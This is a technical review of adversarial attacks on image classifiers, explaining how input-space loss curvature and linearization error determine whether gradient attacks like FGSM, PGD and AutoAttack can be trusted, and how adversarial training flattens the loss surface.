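# Input-space curvature, local linearity and the reliability of gradient-based attacks

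## Loss surfaces, gradient attacks and when a gradient can be trusted

An image classifier is a neural network that computes a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck", from an image's pixel values. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A network that classifies nearly all ordinary photographs correctly will often misclassify one after someone changes its pixels by amounts too small to see. The altered image is an adversarial example, and a procedure for finding one is an attack. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, by altering each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

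Nobody can try every small change to an image, so researchers judge a network's resistance to such changes by attacking it and counting how often the attack fails. Most attacks choose their changes using the gradient, the slope of the network's error as the pixels change. This works well if the slope at the image predicts the error a short distance away fairly well. If it doesn't, the attack can fail on a network that is easy to fool, making the network look more resistant than it is. How strongly a failed attack suggests resistance therefore depends on the shape of the error around the input.

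The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.69 when it is one half, and grows without limit as it approaches zero. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, while an attack changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. Here ℓ(x) denotes the loss at input x, with the weights and the correct label held fixed. The loss surface is the graph of this function, which gives a height above every possible input. (Work on training uses the same phrase for the loss as a function of the weights, which is a different surface.) For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, an input has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the surface lies over a space of 3,072 dimensions.

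The attacker may add a perturbation δ to x, provided its size is at most ε, the perturbation radius. Most work on this subject measures size in the ℓ∞ norm, where no pixel value may change by more than ε and the allowed region is a cube centred on x. In the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of δ, and the region is a ball. A common ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

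### Slope and curvature

The gradient of the loss at x, written g, is the list of the loss's rates of change with respect to each pixel value. A computer gets it from one backward pass through the network, at a cost similar to that of computing the answer itself. The gradient gives the first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the surface as a flat, tilted plane:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀδ

Here gᵀδ is the sum, over all pixel values, of the slope times the change. The second-order approximation adds a term for bending:

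ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. Each eigenvalue λ is the curvature along its eigenvector. Moving a distance t along that eigenvector changes the slope in that direction by λt and adds ½λt² to the loss the plane predicts. If all the eigenvalues are zero, the second-order approximation is the same as the plane.

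This is harder to apply to real networks, because many consist of ReLU units. These pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The scores of such a network are piecewise linear, so their exact Hessian is zero at almost every point, however sharply one piece meets the next. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) instead compared gradients a finite distance apart. For a direction z, they approximated Hz by (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x))/h and deliberately did not let h shrink to zero. They therefore measured curvature at a chosen scale, which is what matters to an attacker who moves a finite distance.

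### Attacks that follow the gradient

Suppose the plane were exact. Then the best perturbation in the ℓ∞ cube would be easy to find: push every pixel value by the full ε, upward where its slope is positive and downward where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

δ = ε · sign(g)

Under the linear approximation, the loss increases by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. Tiny changes do so much damage because their effects add up across pixels. For a linear score with n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation moves the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels although no pixel changes by more than ε. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a shallow classifier misclassified 99.9% of images perturbed by FGSM with ε = 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and a deeper network misclassified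 89.4%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead of one large step. The version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ℓ(xₜ)))

where α is the step size and Π moves any point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ cube this only means clipping each pixel value. (The name says descent, but the attack climbs the loss.) PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps. The attacker usually begins at a random point in the region, and may restart from several such points and keep the best result. Since PGD computes a fresh gradient after each step, it can follow a surface that bends. FGSM and PGD are both first-order attacks: they choose the perturbation from input gradients and nothing else.

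PGD finds a local maximum, a point from which no small move raises the loss. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that PGD comes close to some local optimum under conditions that include a small enough radius and step size. The theorem does not establish whether that optimum is near the best one.

Adversarial training uses the same attacks for defense. The trainer runs an attack on each batch of images and trains the network on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues define the goal as choosing the weights that minimize the average, over the data, of the maximum loss in the allowed region around each image. The attack approximates that maximum. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the clean image and its FGSM counterpart, and cut the error of an MNIST network on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. If the attack is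 strong enough, adversarial training also makes the loss nearly linear near the data.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack. A figure such as 47% is meaningful only with the attack's perturbation radius, norm and search method.

### What a failed attack leaves open

When an attack finds an adversarial example, anyone can confirm it by running the network on it and seeing the wrong answer. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example in the region, or the search may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Computing the true value is NP-hard for networks of any interest, and exact methods do not scale to the large networks in common use.

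Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, distinguish the true adversarial risk from the risk that an attack measures. The true risk is the average of the worst loss in the region around each input. The measured risk is the average of the loss that the attack reaches, so it can't be higher than the true risk. They call the difference the network's obscurity to that attack. Obscurity can only make a network look more robust than it is, and testing on more images doesn't reduce it. The error in ordinary test accuracy, by contrast, is as likely to be too low as too high and shrinks with more data. In their experiments, obscurity sometimes accounted for nearly all of a defense's measured robustness. One CIFAR-10 defense, which cleaned up each image with a generative model before classifying it, kept 75% accuracy under the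 attack in its original evaluation and about 10% under theirs. A denoising defense for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, went from 75% to 0%.

The most common cause of such gaps is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients fail to lead an attack to them. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) applies the term to defenses that leave the model without useful gradients, for instance by replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier. The sensitive directions remain, and an attacker can find them by other means, such as training a substitute network and attacking that. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on some form of masking, and new attacks defeated six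 of those completely and one in part. The paper also notes that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs only one that does. Masking can also arise in training without anyone designing it.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a plain example of an untrustworthy gradient. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant preserves the ranking of the classes for every input, so the adversarial examples stay the same. But the probability of the correct class moves toward 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 defense whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate and divided its scores by a constant, which left its robustness unchanged. PGD, which had been ineffective, then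 gave a much more accurate, and lower, estimate of robust accuracy.

### Attacks without gradients, and AutoAttack

One way to catch gradient masking is to search using only the network's outputs. SimBA, from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019), picks a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones, tries adding and then subtracting a small step along it, and keeps whichever change lowers the probability of the correct class. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a randomly placed square of pixels by the full allowed amount and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. SPSA, an older optimization method that Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack, evaluates the loss at pairs of points on opposite sides of the current image, in random directions, and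 estimates a slope from the differences. It needs no derivative, but it still climbs by an estimated slope, and Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that masking can also affect finite-difference attacks like this.

These searches need far more computation than gradient attacks, and they aren't always stronger. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Uesato and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under a gradient attack and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. They call this "far from conclusive", but it is what one would expect if the gradient were reliable.

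AutoAttack combines both kinds of search, and it has become the common yardstick. It has four parts:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that begins with steps of size 2ε, checks its progress at set intervals, halves the step when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD on a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio. This divides the lead of the correct class over its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect on it. AutoAttack runs a targeted form of it, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
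- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class.
- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The first three use 100 iterations per run. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB. At each step, FAB replaces the boundary between two classes with its first-order approximation, projects onto that flat boundary, and pulls the result back toward the original image. FAB therefore needs gradients too, and Square Attack is the only part of the ensemble that doesn't.

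In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 defended networks, changing only the loss that the attack maximized shifted average robust accuracy by more than four points. Standard PGD at its best step size left 54.84% with the cross-entropy and 50.47% with the ratio loss. On a wider set of over 50 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard by then listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defenses.

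### The linearization error and its guarantee

An ensemble of attacks is a practical answer to the problem of trust. A mathematical answer begins by asking how wrong the tilted plane can be anywhere in the allowed region. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the quantity

γ = the maximum, over all allowed δ, of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − gᵀδ|

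This is the linearization error γ, the largest gap between the true loss and its first-order prediction. It is zero when the loss is linear in the region. Unlike the Hessian at x, it depends on the whole region. If no curvature anywhere in the region exceeds ν in absolute value, then γ is at most ν/2 times the squared Euclidean length of the longest allowed perturbation. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, that squared length is 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, so γ is at most about 1.5ν.

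A small γ makes a one-step attack trustworthy, and the proof is short. Write p(δ) = ℓ(x) + gᵀδ for the linear prediction. Let δ_L be the perturbation that maximizes p, which in the ℓ∞ case is the FGSM perturbation, and let δ_T be the one that maximizes the true loss. Then:

1. ℓ(x + δ_T) ≤ p(δ_T) + γ, because the prediction is never off by more than γ.
2. p(δ_T) ≤ p(δ_L), because δ_L maximizes the prediction.
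3. p(δ_L) ≤ ℓ(x + δ_L) + γ, because the prediction is never off by more than γ at this point either.

Combining these gives ℓ(x + δ_T) ≤ ℓ(x + δ_L) + 2γ, so the one-step attack reaches a loss within 2γ of the true maximum. The same bound holds for any attack that tries the FGSM point among others and keeps the one with the highest loss. The factor of two is needed in general, because the linear approximation can overestimate the loss at the FGSM point by γ and underestimate the loss at the true maximum by γ.

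The first two steps also give an upper bound on the loss that doesn't require running an attack. In the ℓ∞ case, the worst loss is at most ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ. If this bound is below 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability everywhere in the region, so no adversarial example exists there. Whether γ is small enough to give a useful guarantee therefore depends on the loss. A γ of 0.05 is small enough for an image that the network classifies with confidence, but a γ of 10 is too large for any image.

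### Three toy losses

The guarantee holds in only one direction. Three losses simple enough to check by hand show what happens when γ is large. In each, the input starts at the centre, where the loss is 0, and every coordinate of δ can range from −1 to 1.

**(a)** The loss 0.1δ₁ + 2δ₂² has γ = 2, and its gradient at the centre is (0.1, 0). FGSM therefore moves to (1, 0), where the loss is 0.1, while the true maximum is 2.1, at (1, 1) and (1, −1). PGD does no better if it starts at the exact centre, because the slope in the second coordinate stays zero at every step. If it starts at a random point, the second coordinate is almost surely nonzero, so the gradient steps move it further from zero and PGD reaches 2.1.

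**(b)** This example has one coordinate and the loss δ + 2δ². The second derivative is 4 everywhere, the same as the largest curvature in (a), and γ is again 2. The gradient at the centre is 1, so FGSM moves to δ = 1 and reaches a loss of 3. This is the maximum, since the loss at δ = −1 is only 1. The linear approximation predicted a loss of 1 at δ = 1, which is too low by 2, but it gave the right direction. A random start makes the attack less reliable here, because the slope is negative to the left of −0.25. A small-step attack that begins there (37.5% of random starts) moves to δ = −1 and stops at a loss of 1.

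Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, even though the loss is a curved function of a linear score. The loss always rises as the score gets worse, so the corner of the cube that gives the worst score also gives the highest loss. Their logistic regression model for distinguishing threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images.

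**(c)** The last loss also has one coordinate. It falls smoothly from 0 at the centre to −0.5 at a distance of 0.9 on either side, then rises steeply to 1 at the edge. The slope at the centre is zero, so FGSM does not move. An ascent in small steps from anywhere within 0.9 of the centre climbs to the centre and ends at a loss of 0. Only the outermost tenth of the starting points leads to the edge, so one random start succeeds with probability 0.1, and at least one of 20 independent starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88. If the good starting points made up 1% of the region, the probability for 20 starts would be 0.18.

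Low γ is thus sufficient for a trustworthy one-step attack but not necessary. FGSM requires the linear approximation to pick out the right corner, which it can do even when it estimates the loss badly, as in (b). PGD with random starts requires gradient ascent to get close to the maximum loss from a reasonable share of starting points, which holds in (a) and mostly fails in (c).

Mądry and colleagues looked for something like (c) in real networks. For five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image. On both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the end points were far apart but their losses were close together, with no outliers. This is good evidence against hidden peaks that a modest share of starts would lead to, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out isolated higher peaks. In high dimensions, a set of starting points can also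 be wide in every direction and still have so little volume that no random start lands in it. With 3,072 dimensions, a cube with sides 99% as long as those of the allowed region fills only about four parts in 10¹⁴ of it.

### Reliable attacks and robust networks

The claim that low curvature makes attacks reliable is easily confused with the claim that it makes networks robust. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observe that simple attacks do nearly as well as complex ones against adversarially trained networks, and attribute this to the low curvature of the loss. They also argue that low curvature is a source of the networks' robustness. The 2γ guarantee directly supports the first claim, but the second needs further support.

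A perfectly linear loss with a steep slope has zero curvature and zero γ, yet FGSM finds its exact maximum and the network fails on nearly everything. In contrast, the loss 0.01 · sin(100δ), with δ between −1 and 1, has a second derivative that reaches 100 and a γ of about 1, so the gradient at the centre is useless for predicting the loss across the region. But a network with this loss would be completely safe in the region because the loss never rises above 0.01.

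The confusion arises because curvature enters the ceiling ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ only through the last term. Qin and colleagues prove a closely related bound, under which the loss changes by at most |gᵀδ| + γ for every allowed δ. Making a network robust by this route requires keeping the starting loss, the slope and the linearization error all small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' theorem for the second claim compares losses of different curvature with the gradient and the starting loss held fixed, but both change during training. A regularizer (a penalty added to the training loss) might reduce curvature and let the slope grow, or reduce both.

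Much the same distinction reconciles two claims about linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues credited linearity with making networks robust. Both can be right, because a steep linear loss is fragile and a shallow one is robust. But Goodfellow and colleagues' view is questionable as a description of ordinary networks, because *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear pieces of the network, with significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

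### Measuring linearity with gradients

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) defines gradient alignment, a popular measure of local linearity, as the average cosine between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point in the region around it. It is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 when the two gradients are almost perpendicular. It takes little compute and needs no search. But the loss surface can be smoother toward random neighbours than toward the points an attacker would choose, so alignment can overstate linearity in the directions that matter for an attack. It can also be low when FGSM is exact, as in toy (b), where it is only 0.25.

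γ avoids averaging because it is a maximum over the whole region, and this brings back the original difficulty. Someone has to find the maximum. Qin and colleagues estimate it with 50 steps of PGD, using gradients of the linearization error in place of gradients of the loss. The instrument that is supposed to tell whether gradient ascent can be trusted is itself gradient ascent. What it returns is also a bound on the wrong side: any δ one tries shows that γ is at least so large, while the guarantee needs to know that γ is at most so large.

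Toy (c) shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the final rise from −0.5 to 1 is a straight line. The linear prediction is 0 everywhere, so the linearization error is the absolute value of the loss. This error climbs to 0.5 at a distance of 0.9, drops to 0 at about 0.933, where the loss crosses zero, and then climbs to 1 at the edge. Ascent on the error finds the true γ of 1 only from starts beyond 0.933, which are about 6.7% of all starts. The rest end at 0.5 and give a ceiling of 0.5, when the true maximum is 1. So in this example the check is more likely to fail than the attack, which succeeds from 10% of starts.

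Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised the same kind of objection to CLEVER, a score meant to estimate how large a perturbation a network can withstand. CLEVER samples gradients at random points near the input and infers from them how fast the output can change. Goodfellow's counterexample rounds each pixel value to one of 256 levels before passing the image to an ordinary, undefended network. The combined function is a staircase with zero gradient almost everywhere, so CLEVER samples only zeros and rates the network as perfectly robust, although it is about as easy to fool as before. As Goodfellow puts it, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient ascent on the linearization error would also stall on that staircase, because it too would follow a gradient of zero. A small measured γ may therefore mean only that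 the search stalled, although a large one does prove that the loss departs from its linear approximation.

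## What adversarial training does to the loss surface

Adversarial training makes the loss surface much flatter around the data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this in 2018 on a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They first trained the network on ordinary images, then fine-tuned it on adversarial examples for 20 passes through CIFAR-10 or 10 through SVHN. The examples came from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. They compared the network before and after fine-tuning, rather than training a second network adversarially from scratch, to isolate the effect of the adversarial examples from other differences between training runs.

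### The curvature profile

For each network, they estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss, sorted them by size, and averaged the sorted lists over 100 random test images to get what they call the curvature profile. In the original network only a few eigenvalues were large, so the surface bent sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. Fine-tuning greatly lowered the profile on both datasets.

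The full Hessian has about 9.4 million entries, and computing them all for every image would take a lot of compute. Eigenvalue routines need only the Hessian's product with chosen vectors. The simplest routine, power iteration, repeatedly multiplies a random vector by H, rescaling it each time, until it points along the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue. With the finite-difference formula above, each product Hz requires computing two gradients.

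The step h can greatly affect the curvature estimate in a ReLU network. Suppose a score is flat up to a distance of 0.01 from the image and then rises with slope 1. Its exact second derivative at the image is zero, and so is the estimate from a step of 0.005. A step of 0.02 crosses the kink and gives (1 − 0)/0.02 = 50. An attacker with a radius of 0.03 would also reach the kink, so 50 is the better estimate for judging that attack.

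The exact Hessian of the loss is not zero even in a ReLU network, because the loss is a curved function of the scores. Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, separate it into two parts. The first comes from the curved function that turns scores into a loss. The second comes from bending in the scores themselves, and it vanishes almost everywhere. For the cross-entropy, what remains is

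H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where J is the matrix of slopes of every class score with respect to every pixel value, and p is the list of class probabilities. This formula leaves out all the kinks. Li and Spratling used the exact Hessian anyway, and checked it in two ways: against gradient alignment on the same networks, and against the Hessian of twin networks with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU. All three measures followed the same trend during adversarial training, which supports the exact Hessian for comparing networks but not as an absolute measure of bending.

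### Simple and complex attacks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then attacked both CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 4/255. The entries are robust accuracies:

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD-7 | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD-20 | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Tested with FGSM alone, the original network appears to have 38% robust accuracy, but almost none of its answers survive a better attack. On the fine-tuned network, FGSM overstates robust accuracy by only about four points. It causes errors on 39% of images there, about nine tenths of the errors that PGD-20 causes. On the original network it causes errors on 62% of images, about six tenths of the PGD-20 errors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the small gap on the fine-tuned network as a paradox, in that the more robust network is also "easier to fool". The phrase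 is a little misleading, because FGSM fools the fine-tuned network less often than the original.

Low curvature is the obvious explanation, and another of their measurements suggests that the direction of the remaining curvature also helps. The cosine between the gradient and the eigenvector of largest curvature, averaged over 1,000 test images, rose from 0.43 before fine-tuning to 0.90 after. Two random directions in this space would give about 0.02. If the alignment were perfect, so that Hg = λg, a step of length t along g would change the gradient from g to (1 + tλ)g, which points the same way as long as tλ stays above −1. The linear prediction would then still give the right direction of ascent, even though it would get the size of the loss wrong, as in toy (b) above.

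These figures come from a small radius, so they don't show that a simple attack is always enough for an adversarially trained network. The quadratic term in the loss grows with the square of the radius, so at 8/255 the same curvature contributes four times as much to the loss. There are also stronger attacks than PGD-20. Qin and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained Wide-ResNet-28-8, a larger convolutional network, at 8/255. A 20-step attack left 56.76% accuracy. An attack with 200 steps and 20 random restarts left 53.96%, and one that targeted every wrong class in turn left 48.79%.

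Most of that drop came from changing the target rather than adding steps. The strongest attack still used gradients, so gradients did lead to those adversarial examples once the attack was maximizing the right function. Qin and colleagues nevertheless suggest that some gradient masking may survive standard adversarial training. A small gap between FGSM and PGD-20 is therefore weak evidence that either is close to the true worst case.

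### How strong the training attack has to be

Adversarial training flattens the surface only if the attack used in training is strong enough. Qin and colleagues trained five Wide-ResNet-28-10 models on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, each with a different number of PGD steps (1, 2, 4, 8 or 16) to generate the training examples. During training they estimated the linearization error γ on the training images.

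With one or two steps, γ was on the order of 10, and the trained networks had 0% accuracy under the attack that targets every wrong class. With four or more steps, γ was on the order of 0.1, and robust accuracy was 45.91%, 46.03% and 46.14% for 4, 8 and 16 steps. If γ is 0.1, the 2γ guarantee means that FGSM reaches a loss within 0.2 of the highest in the region, so no other allowed perturbation could push the probability of the correct class more than about 18% below its value under FGSM. If γ is 10, the guarantee only places FGSM within 20 of the highest loss, which is too loose to be useful.

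A stalled search probably doesn't explain the small values, since the same 50-step search found large errors on the rougher surfaces, where ascent should be harder.

The number of attack steps used in training seems to have a threshold effect on robust accuracy. Nearly all of the gain came from going from two steps to four. Going from four to 16 added a quarter of a point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. The two networks with 0% robust accuracy also had the lowest clean accuracies of the five, 84.42% and 83.67%. When the training attack is too weak, training can lower its loss by bending the loss surface so that the attack ends at a harmless input.

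The threshold number of steps varies. Li and Spratling, drawing on Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, note that two-step training also fails suddenly when the radius is larger or training lasts longer.

### Why training on perturbed images flattens the surface

Li and Spratling give an explanation that also covers the failures. To second order, the loss on a perturbed image is ℓ(x) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ, and adversarial training changes the weights to lower this sum. A single pixel value contributes gᵢδᵢ, and a weight update that lowers this product moves the slope gᵢ in the direction opposite to δᵢ. The slope therefore shrinks if gᵢ and δᵢ have the same sign, meaning the attack pushed the pixel uphill, and gets steeper if the attack pushed it downhill. Likewise, an entry Hᵢⱼ of the Hessian shrinks in magnitude if it has the same sign as δᵢδⱼ and grows if it has the opposite sign.

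A strong attack gets most of the important signs right, so training on its examples reduces both slope and curvature. On a highly curved surface, a weak attack gets many of these signs wrong, and training then increases the corresponding terms. This argument is better read as a mechanism than as a proof, because it treats each term separately even though they all depend on the same weights.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove a result for a narrower case that concerns only the slope. They consider an attack that maximizes the distance between the scores of the clean and the perturbed image. Training against PGD with this objective is equivalent to penalizing the operator norm of J, the largest change in the scores per unit of perturbation. Each attack step multiplies the perturbation by J on the forward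 pass and by its transpose on the backward pass, which makes PGD a form of power iteration.

The linearization behind this is exact only while the perturbed image stays in the same linear piece of the network as the original. At the usual radii the image often leaves that piece, and the usual attack maximizes a different objective, the cross-entropy. Roth and colleagues nevertheless found in experiments that adversarially trained networks were significantly more linear around the data than ordinary ones, and that penalizing the operator norm directly had the same effect.

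It is therefore hard to credit robustness to low curvature alone, because the slope falls at the same time. The two are linked mathematically because J appears twice in the formula for H. If every score's slope falls by a factor of k and the probabilities stay the same, the exact Hessian falls by a factor of k². In Li and Spratling's measurements on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an average gradient norm of 276 and a curvature of 17.22, measured as the sum of the absolute values of the 20 largest eigenvalues. A network trained with PGD-10 had 30.9 and 0.117, so its slope was about 9 times smaller and its curvature about 147 times smaller. The smaller slope would by itself account for a factor of roughly 80 in curvature. This comparison is rough because the gradient of the loss also depends on how confident the network is, but it suggests that much of the measured drop in curvature comes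 with the smaller slope.

### Curvature grows back in long training

The flattening also weakens if training goes on too long. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images, usually from around the first learning-rate cut. When Li and Spratling trained for 200 epochs with PGD-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 46.50% at the best checkpoint to 40.42% at the end, while clean accuracy stayed near 83.5%.

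They found that input curvature rises during such runs. Earlier work had reported this for the sudden collapse of single-step training but not, to their knowledge, for training that avoids the collapse. They also measured the training attack's effectiveness over time by dividing the increase in loss it achieved by the increase PGD-50 achieved on the same images. This ratio fell steadily as the curvature grew.

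A correlation over time could have many causes, so they intervened in both directions. In one test, they weakened strong PGD-20 perturbations by shrinking them or flipping some of their signs, then trained an already robust network on them for one epoch. The weaker the perturbations, the more curved the surface became. In the other test, they compared attacks on networks of varying curvature, some of which they had made by adding random noise to the weights. Both attacks, FGSM and PGD-10, became less effective as curvature rose, especially FGSM. The two effects therefore form a feedback loop in which a more curved surface weakens the training attack, which lets the surface curve further.

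Li and Spratling see the root of robust overfitting in the part of adversarial training that lowers the loss on clean images, not in this loop. As they subtracted a larger share of the clean loss from the training objective, the gap between training and test images under attack narrowed. They couldn't explain why lowering the clean loss leads to robust overfitting.

Among their final networks, curvature also tracked robustness only loosely once it was low. PGD-10 training combined with CURE, the curvature penalty that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built from their finding, produced a curvature of 0.020 and 42.38% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD-10 training combined with weight averaging and guidance from two previously trained networks produced about twice the curvature, 0.042, but a higher accuracy of 49.26%.

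### Flatness that comes from confidence

Curvature can also be low for a reason unrelated to robustness. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) study how flat the loss is with respect to the weights of a network's last layers, rather than its inputs. They derive a formula in which this flatness depends on the size of the weights, the size of the features and the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) over the classes. That sum is close to zero when the network is nearly certain of its answer, whether the answer is right or wrong.

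Walter and colleagues proved that flatness in this sense limits how fast the loss can rise near an input, but the guarantee covers only a limited neighbourhood. They then tracked sharpness during a 10-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255 on ordinarily trained networks. Sharpness rose at first, peaked at the decision boundary, and dropped to almost zero while the loss stayed high. The adversarial examples ended up in wide, flat regions where the network misclassified them with high confidence, which the paper calls the "Uncanny Valley".

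The same confidence factor appears in the input Hessian, through the term diag(p) − ppᵀ. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one leads by a score of 2, and that lead changes at a rate of 1 per unit of input. The correct class then has probability 0.88, and the curvature is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.105. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises the lead to 20 and reduces the curvature by a factor of about 500,000, but every adversarial example stays where it was. Low curvature at the image could therefore be due only to large scores.

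Very confident predictions can't make the curvature look small once it is divided by the length of the gradient. In the example, this normalized curvature is the probability of the correct class times the slope of that class's lead, so multiplying the scores by 10 raises it from 0.88 to 10.

### A transformer on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured normalized curvature on a much larger scale than the early work. Their network was a Swin Transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches, trained on ImageNet. It uses smooth activation functions in place of ReLU, so its exact Hessian doesn't miss any kinks. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training with three PGD steps, and a penalty on the size of the input gradient that uses only unperturbed images. The robust accuracies are for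 AutoAttack at ε = 4/255, and the other columns are averages over validation images:

| Training | Robust accuracy | Gradient length | Normalized curvature | Local linearity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 28.7 | about 10⁴ | 3.55 × 10⁻³ |
| Gradient penalty | 51.58% | 0.31 | 2.15 | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Adversarial | 56.12% | 0.31 | 2.17 | 0.82 × 10⁻⁵ |

Adversarial training lowered the normalized curvature by more than three orders of magnitude, so the 2018 finding is not limited to small convolutional networks, and confidence can't explain it. The gradient penalty lowered the curvature just as much. Adversarial training gave slightly higher curvature than the penalty, but the difference of 0.02 is tiny compared with the standard deviation of about 1.8 across images, and the order was reversed in another sample of 1,000 images.

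Two networks with the same slope and curvature at the images thus differed by 4.5 points in robust accuracy. Their loss surfaces differ further from the images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues followed a straight line from each clean image to the end point of a five-step PGD attack, and found that a short distance from the image, the gradient-penalty network's curvature rose well above the adversarially trained network's. The gradient-penalty network's loss was lower very close to the image and higher beyond.

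The local linearity error in the last column also covers the whole allowed region. It compares the loss at a point between two random points in the region with a straight-line interpolation of the loss between them, and squares the difference. The adversarially trained network had about half the error of the other network. A measurement at the image alone leaves out the part of the surface where these two networks differ, which matters when judging an attack that moves the full distance ε.

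### Recent measurements at the decision boundary

Newer work mostly confirms the flattening, although much of it measures the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) instead examines the loss over inputs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training with a loss built from a quadratic upper bound gave a visibly flatter surface and smaller dominant eigenvalues. The eigenvalues are better evidence than the pictures, which show the surface along the gradient and one random direction. A random direction will usually miss the few directions in which the surface bends most.

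*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) compares the decision boundaries of standard and robust classifiers. For every architecture and dataset tested, the standard classifier's boundary was significantly more curved. Among the robust classifiers, lower curvature correlated with higher robust accuracy, whether the networks were trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations. This correlation across trained networks does not establish which property causes the other.

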